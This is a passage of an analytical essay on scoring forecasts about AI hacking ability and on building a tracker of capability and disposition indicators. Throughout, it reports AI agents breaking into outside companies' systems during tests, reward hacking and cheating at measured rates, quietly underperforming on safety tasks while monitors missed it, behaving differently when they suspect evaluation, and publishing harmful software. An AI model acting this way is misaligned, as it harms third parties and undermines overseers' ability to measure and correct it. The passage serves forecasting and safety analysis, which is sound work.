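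AI 2027 rounds both answers to about a year, or 3,000 hours, and has OpenBrain's best model reach that level around October 2027. Its projected horizon for December 2026 is only 5 hours. Going from 5 hours to 3,000 takes

log₂(3,000/5) ≈ 9.2 doublings

That would last until mid-2030 at AISI's estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, or until early 2029 at 2.9 months, roughly the rate AISI's larger token budget implies. The high probabilities for late 2027 therefore depend more on Dean's assumption that AI will greatly speed up AI research than on the poll.

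The poll is weak evidence because nobody had seen an AI complete a hacking task anywhere near that long, and the published result is a single number with no spread. Dean also adjusted the probabilities for security. For the scenario's Chinese company, the poll implied a 50% chance of self-exfiltration in December 2027, but he cut that to 10% because he expected much stronger protection by then.

### What the 2026 incidents resolve

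The Hugging Face break-in was one of several cases that summer in which models reached real systems during security tests, mostly using the basic methods Martin describes.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January 2026, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious. Seven is a tiny number compared with those totals, but most of the runs probably gave the model no easy way onto the internet, so the rate must have been higher among the runs that did.

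None of the Anthropic cases counts as self-exfiltration. An agent can break into another company's computer while the model stays on its developer's servers and sends commands from there. Anthropic reported that Claude had not copied itself out in any of the first three incidents. AISI found that no agent had tried to break out of the isolated environment in its test that ended on 28 July.

Whether partial subversion happened is harder to judge. For several days in July, OpenAI's agents used its computers for an attack that the company didn't know about, which resembles unmonitored work with unwitting overseers. But the agents hadn't taken over those computers, which OpenAI had assigned to them, and the company could presumably have ended the runs. A strict scorer would say that partial subversion didn't happen, but if a lenient one counted it, a forecast of 1% would get a Brier score of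 0.98.

If the strict reading is right, Dean's low figures are still untested, because they apply only when a model tries, and the known attempts were much smaller. In one, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model tried and failed to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure from outside. A single failure would be unsurprising whether the true chance of success was 1% or 50%.

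In April 2026 FutureSearch wrote that it was "easy to imagine" that by January 2027 someone would catch a model trying to replicate itself or pursue its own goals. That phrase doesn't state a probability, and the main summer incidents don't fit the description. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and AISI concluded that its agents had acted to complete the challenge it set them.

### Mistakes or recklessness

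Anthropic's assessment of its incidents became harsher over time. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic therefore judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model isn't made to behave as intended. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

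In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs, the model recognized at some point that the company was real but carried on, assuming that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the case with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often, so its error was mostly about whether it had permission.

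Claude Mythos 5 is more worrying. It published harmful software on a public registry while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. In reruns, stronger hints that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

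The AISI test also points to differences between models. AISI's breakdown implies that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models never did in their 44 combined runs. AISI and Anthropic already knew that models cheat, but AISI wrote that the extent and severity exceeded what it had anticipated, and Anthropic said the same of its pre-release tests.

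### How often models cheat now

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, not hacking tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. The rates for Claude and Grok below come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

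| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would also score 0.8%, so a low average can hide a scenario where the model cheats often.

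OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra are also good. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its monitors raised roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack slips malicious code into software that other people will install. Astra ran such attacks in 29.2% of the AISI simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

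Both findings can be true because OpenAI simulated everyday coding work, while AISI gave the model a hacking task with its cyber filters off. The two tests lead to opposite conclusions about whether Astra was "better behaved" than Sol.

The number of flags also depends on how much the monitors catch:

flags = incidents × share detected

The halving in flags from Sol to Astra is not a reliable measure of how much behaviour improved, because monitors may have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. To use invented figures, if they caught 80% of Sol's and 40% of Astra's, flags would halve with no change in behaviour. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model underperformed on some safety research tasks without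 saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Some of the improvement is probably genuine, since Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests.

### Why the rate depends on the scenario

A small change in conditions can greatly change how often models cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Of the agents that could see no earlier work by teammates, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Cheating spread even when the teammate's cheat was rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This fits what happened at Hugging Face, where most agents that could see others joining the attack joined too.

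Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Four models, though, cheated more under stricter wording. A model's tendency to cheat can also distort measures of its ability. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but passed only 26.1% without cheating.

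Kouremetis reports that an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in just 0.3% of Cybench records. The detection methods differed, and the models and tasks may have too. NIST warns that its figures cover only what its tool detected and don't measure how any model behaves in general.

Reports from ordinary use can't give a true rate either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, including 237 of unauthorized access. Nobody has verified these reports or knows how many sessions passed without trouble.

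### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. One way to write the measured rate is

measured rate = q·s + (1 − q)·r

Here q is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, s is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and r is how often it misbehaves in the others. Suppose s is 1% and r is 20%. If q is 80% in testing, the measured rate of misbehavior is 4.8%. If q is only 10% in real use, the true rate there is about 18%.

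A test can also overstate the rate in use, because a model that thinks nothing is real may see no harm in an attack. With s at 30% and r at 5%, the same test would show a rate of 25%, while the rate in use would be 7.5%.

It is hard to tell from a simulation how a model would act on real systems. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and reports that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped in a real one, but in the original incident Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

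For OpenAI's models, the bigger worry is that the measured cheating rate may be too low. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's results, showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions more generally that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

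### Direction, timing and form

Forecasters were broadly right that models trained to score well would look for unintended ways to score. Developers have not trained this behavior out of them in the decade since 2016.

There is little to score on timing. Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave no dates, and the dates in AI 2027 were too late for the more serious behaviour. In the scenario, models are still only misleading their developers in April 2027, but the earliest known Claude break-in happened in January 2026. Also in April 2027, OpenBrain wonders whether Agent-3's falling rate of dishonesty means that it is more honest or just better at lying. OpenAI's results for Astra raised much the same doubt seven months earlier, in September 2026. These differences are weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, because a story about one possible future doesn't rule out events it leaves out.

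Forecasters predicted only parts of how the models behaved. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treated reward hacking and harmful side effects as separate problems, but in the 2026 incidents they occurred together, as agents chasing a score damaged outside organizations. Dean's subversion forecasts were about a different danger, an AI with superhuman hacking skills and goals of its own. The models that summer mostly broke in using basic methods while working on their assigned tasks, so anyone watching only for attempts to survive or spread would have missed them.

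## Setting up a tracker

Many of the forecasts so far were hard to score because nobody had settled some detail in advance, such as what counts as an "advanced" attack. Anyone keeping a tracker can avoid this by deciding early what to watch and what evidence will settle each question.

### The routine

1. Choose a few indicators. Six that someone keeps up to date are more useful than twenty that go stale. They should include at least one for ability, one for real-world harm and one for disposition.
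2. Write down a forecast for each indicator, with a probability or a median, a date, and a rule that names the source that will settle it. The rule should also cover what happens if that source publishes nothing.
3. Log every result with its test conditions: the model version, token budget, number of attempts, scaffold, safeguards and starting access.
4. Score on fixed dates, such as the first week of each quarter. A keeper who scores only after big news will mostly score the questions that came out Yes.
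5. Replace a test before it saturates, and run the old and new tests side by side for two or three model releases so that the results can be joined into one series.

Dates matter in step 3 because results can be published weeks after the tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK’s hardest AI hacking test* (2026) dates AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, before OpenAI released the model. AISI published the results on 1 December, after OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards. An entry with only "GPT-6.2 Astra, 1 December" would be almost three weeks late and would suggest that AISI had tested the public product.

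In step 4, it helps if the person who settles a question has no stake in the answer. Eli Lifland resolved the questions in the AI 2025 survey and chose the scoring method, and stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, according to AI Futures Project. Someone working alone can ask a colleague to settle the unclear cases. When a forecast changes, the new number should go on a new line, because the old forecast can't be scored if it has been overwritten.

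For step 5, work on a new test may have to start when the best score on the old one is only about 45%, if the new test is to be ready when that score reaches 80%. The best score on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, rose from Claude Mythos 5's 37% in June 2026 to GPT-6 Astra's 59% in September, or about 0.32 log-odds a month. At that rate it would reach 80% in a little over three months, by early December. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and five months before reaching 80%, the score would be about 45%. These figures are very approximate because the rate comes from just two models.

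Scores on Irregular's FrontierCyber have more room to rise, since GPT-6 Astra solved only 38% of the challenges. If the best score rose as fast as it has on CyScenarioBench, it would reach 80% around March 2027.

### The indicators

| Indicator | What it measures | Who publishes it | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Length of security task, in expert time, that a model finishes at a set success rate | AISI | Irregularly | Too few long tasks to measure the best models |
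| Range completions | Share of attempts that end in a full intrusion on a simulated network | AISI | Irregularly | Few ranges, with no active defenders |
| Cost per completion | Money spent for each successful intrusion | AISI | With some range results | Price changes can look like changes in ability |
| Exploit benchmarks | Share of real flaws or products that a model can exploit | Irregular, OpenAI, academic groups | Around major releases | They saturate quickly |
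| Open-weight lag | Age of the closed models that the best open model matches | AISI, Epoch AI | Irregularly | Slow to show a recent jump by closed models |
| Disclosed and patched vulnerabilities | Flaws that people find and fix | Software makers | With each update | Rises when defenders search harder |
| Reported attacks | Incidents that victims report or agencies handle | NCSC, FBI | Yearly, with occasional alerts | Often unclear how much AI the attackers used |
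| Disposition: cheating | Share of ordinary tasks on which a model breaks the rules | Gray Swan | Public tracker since December 2026 | Depends heavily on the scenario |
| Disposition: going out of scope | Share of security tests in which a model attacks something outside its task | AISI | Irregularly | Models may act differently if they suspect a test |
| Disposition: real incidents | Break-ins by models that nobody told to attack that target | OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI | After investigations | Companies may miss incidents or not publish them |

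Ability and disposition need separate rows because they can move in different directions, which a single "risk score" would hide. Results can also differ between disposition rows. For example, GPT-6 Astra looked better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work but worse in AISI's security tests.

Cost per completion should include the failures:

cost per completion = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

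If a run costs $50 and one in four runs succeeds, each completion costs $200 on average. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so its median cost of $168 per run reasonably approximates its cost per completion. For a model that never succeeds, cost per completion is undefined, so the log should list the total spent instead.

Counts of attacks need a fixed definition. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, gives the NCSC's total for its 2025 review as 204 "nationally significant" incidents, meaning those in the top three of its severity categories. A year later the figure was 80, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), a 61% fall during a year in which AI hacking ability grew very quickly. Before drawing conclusions from that fall, whoever keeps the tracker should check that the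 NCSC sorted incidents the same way in both years. The agency also has other counts. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organizations in the year to May 2026. Switching between these counts would produce a false trend.

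### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Its developer can't monitor how it is used, and users can often remove its safeguards. The lag is therefore roughly how long defenders have after an ability first appears in a closed model before anyone can run a model that has it.

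In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
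| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The two ends of the 4-to-7-month range come from the same model, GLM-5.2, on different kinds of test, so the range is not a margin of error. DeepSeek V4-Pro falls outside it on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking. The evidence that the gap has narrowed is therefore better for short tasks than for whole intrusions. AISI also treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence, because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

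AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Lower prices could shorten it further for an attacker on a fixed budget. At the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models always solved. The price of one Opus attempt would buy about 45 DeepSeek attempts. If DeepSeek had a 2% chance of solving a harder task on each independent attempt, 45 attempts would give it about a 60% chance, though extra attempts don't help with a task it can never solve.

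A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller gap in ability. If task length doubles every d months, a lag of L months means that the best closed models can finish tasks

2^(L/d)

times as long as the best open models can. A lag of 7 months with a doubling time of 4.7 months gives a factor of 2.8. A lag of 4 months with a doubling time of 2.9 months gives 2.6. The lag could therefore fall by almost half and leave the gap nearly unchanged, if closed models sped up at the same time.

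The July figure also doesn't cover the jump that closed models made in April, because GLM-5.2 matched models from before it. AISI warned that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Whether they do is a good first test for a tracker. If the lag held at 4 to 7 months, an open model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview should have come out between August and November 2026. If later tests find that none did, the lag has grown. AISI planned to test another open model, Kimi K3, in the same way once its developer released the weights.

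### Why vulnerability counts can mislead

Martin reports, from a speech by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, that by autumn 2026 large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Such numbers are an unreliable measure of the threat, because defenders use the same kinds of model as attackers to search their own code. The British government tried AI systems on its own networks in a four-week pilot, Project DROMOS, then extended it to live systems and found hundreds of potential security issues. In late October, AI helped to find two critical flaws in a programming language that about 70% of websites depend on, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). Companies and governments then rushed to issue updates. Both searches would raise the count of flaws, though they probably made systems safer.

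Suppose, for example, that a program has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker's tool will find 50 of them at random. If defenders have found and fixed 100 of the 1,000, about 45 of the attacker's 50 will still work. If defenders have fixed 600, only about 20 will. The number of disclosed flaws is six times higher in the second case, but the attacker has less than half as many to use.

If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which makes it more valuable for defenders to search first. But a fix protects only the machines that install it, and finding new flaws does little to stop attackers who rely on old ones. The NCSC found that even state-linked attackers often used flaws whose fixes were already available, and it expects AI to do more to scale up existing techniques than to find new flaws.

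The count is most useful alongside the number of flaws that attackers have exploited. In early November, officials had seen the count surge without a matching rise in exploited flaws. That pattern suggests defenders were ahead, though it could also mean that attackers had not yet caught up, or that nobody had noticed the attacks. If both numbers rose steeply together, it would be much harder to credit the increase to defenders alone.

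### Forecasts to score next

The NCSC published its annual review on 3 November 2026, the same month as its assessment of AI and cyber intrusion to 2028. The table lists the NCSC's main open forecasts and those from two survey projects.

| Forecast | Made | Probability or median | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC: AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure | November 2026 | "Highly likely" (80–90%) | "By 2028" |
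| NCSC: China, Russia and other states "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" | November 2026 | "Highly likely" (80–90%) | "By 2028" |
| NCSC: attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure | June 2026 | "Likely" (55–75%) | "By 2028" |
| NCSC: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | May 2025 | "Unlikely" (25–35%) | "To 2027" |
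| AI 2026 survey: benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion | By 25 January 2026 | A median for each question | End of 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | May–June 2026 | $25 billion (slow AI progress) or $31 billion (rapid) | End of 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: the US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds | May–June 2026 | 25%, 50% and 75% | 2028, 2030 and 2034 |
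| Forecasting Research Institute: an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | May–June 2026 | 62% | End of 2050 |

The ransomware forecast is the NCSC's most specific, but "by 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) implies a third deadline, November 2028. "AI-powered" is also ambiguous. Almost any definition would include malware that queries an AI model while it runs, but only a loose one would include ordinary ransomware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help. A strict rule could require a British government body to say publicly that the malware itself used a model. The tracker's keeper can score the loose version separately, but should write down both rules before any candidate attack appears.

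A distant deadline needn't mean waiting two years to learn anything. Take 85% as the middle of "highly likely" and the end of 2028 as the deadline, 26 months after the forecast. If the risk is the same every month, the chance that the attack happens within the first 14 months, by the end of 2027, is

1 − 0.15^(14/26) ≈ 64%

If nothing has happened by then, whoever keeps the tracker has some reason to lower the forecast, though it could still prove right. In this model, the chance of an attack during 2028 would be about 58%.

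Some of the NCSC's statements are less useful for a tracker. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations and "unlikely" to fundamentally change attackers' goals. Almost any increase would confirm the first statement, and it is hard to imagine what would clearly refute the second.

The forecasts in the AI 2026 survey resolve first, at the end of December. Whoever keeps the tracker should save the survey's questions and resolution rules before anyone knows the results. In the previous year's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. A forecaster's views on AI timelines may therefore be a poor guide to how accurate their other predictions will be.

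On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count for its question about government restrictions, because the question was about initial release and Anthropic had already released both models. Anyone tracking the question only as "a government restricts a model" would have scored it as a Yes.

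The question about major harm runs to 2050, but experts also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62% chance of the event by 2050 gives about a 16% chance by 2031. Cyberattacks were among the causes respondents mentioned most often, but the question covers every kind of AI-driven harm, so a Yes might not involve hacking.

### A worked entry: the next AISI range

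Thesis9 reports that AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. Because of a setup error, the first version tested something closer to starting with a foothold. A tracker entry made on 5 December 2026 might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will AISI report that a model completed the next version of Zero Energy from the outside starting point in at least half of its runs? |
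| Deadline | 30 June 2027 |
| Source | AISI's own publication |
| Conditions | At least ten completed runs, with no human help |
| If AISI publishes no such test in time | Void, with no score |
| Forecast | 65% |

The forecast depends mostly on whether the Astra models needed the extra access that the error gave them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access and failed, so the access was not enough on its own, but it may still have been necessary. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it was. A newer model might still get in from outside by June, so give a Yes a 40% chance in that case. If the access wasn't necessary, a Yes is much more likely, perhaps 80%. It is not higher because AISI may have closed the routes that the models found, and a range with no planted route might have no way in from outside at all. The total is

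0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.64

which rounds to 65%. These inputs are judgements, and writing them down lets a critic attack the one they disagree with.

By the same numbers, a Yes would lower the chance that the extra access was necessary from 40% to 0.16/0.64 = 25%, and a No would raise it to 0.24/0.36 ≈ 67%. The Brier score would be 0.12 for a Yes and 0.42 for a No.

The tracker should include a second entry for the same question about the inside starting point, with a forecast of perhaps 90%. The two answers together are more informative than either alone.

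| From outside | From inside | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Raise forecasts of attacks that start from the internet. The missing first stage no longer counts against calling the attack "end-to-end" |
| No | Yes | Treat getting in as the main obstacle, and keep forecasts about what happens after a breach |
| No | No | Trust the December result less as a guide to other networks, and check what AISI made harder |
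| Yes | No | Check the test conditions first, since the inside start should be easier |
| Void | Void | Change nothing about ability, and set a new deadline |

Under the void rule, the questions that resolve will lean towards Yes if AISI publishes successes sooner than failures. A third entry, on whether AISI publishes any result by June, would help show how large this bias is. AISI also expects to test models from other companies, and the log should record each one, including those that fail.

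### How trackers go wrong

A change in token budget can look like progress. A tracker that recorded AISI's two-hour horizon (at 2.5 million tokens) one quarter and its 14-hour horizon (at 50 million) the next would show 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the old rate, even though no model had changed. To guard against this in its study of open models, AISI repeated the narrow tests with the larger budget and more tasks. Each open model still matched the same closed models.

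Mixing results with safeguards on and off can reverse a trend. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15% of FrontierCyber and GPT-6 Astra solved 38%, so the solve rate rose about 2.5 times. But in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Sol let through 41% of requests and Astra 8.5%. Multiplying each model's two figures gives about 6% for Sol and 3% for Astra, a crude guess at how often an attacker would get past the refusals and succeed. By that measure, Astra looks about half as dangerous as Sol, even though it is more capable. The product isn't a real probability, because the two tests used different requests, but it shows why the log needs separate columns for results with safeguards on and off.

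The best run is a poor summary because it improves with the number of attempts. A model that finishes a range 10% of the time has a 27% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten. The log should always include the number of attempts and the average or median result. Including the best run is optional.

Counting one model's results as separate pieces of evidence makes a keeper too confident. Suppose n questions have outcomes whose average correlation is ρ. They carry about as much information as

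n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Ten questions that all depend on how good the next OpenAI model is might have a correlation of 0.8, which makes them worth only about 1.2. Grouping results by model release and giving each group equal weight is a simple way to correct for this. A Yes on five benchmarks in the same week then counts as one success for the forecaster.

Unpublished models are the hardest problem to fix. OpenAI had Astra weeks before its release, and the company never released the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Every forecast should specify whether it covers the best model that exists or the best one with published results. Only a forecast about published results can be scored on time. If a company later reveals it had a stronger model, the tracker's keeper can add the earlier date in a separate column without changing the original score.
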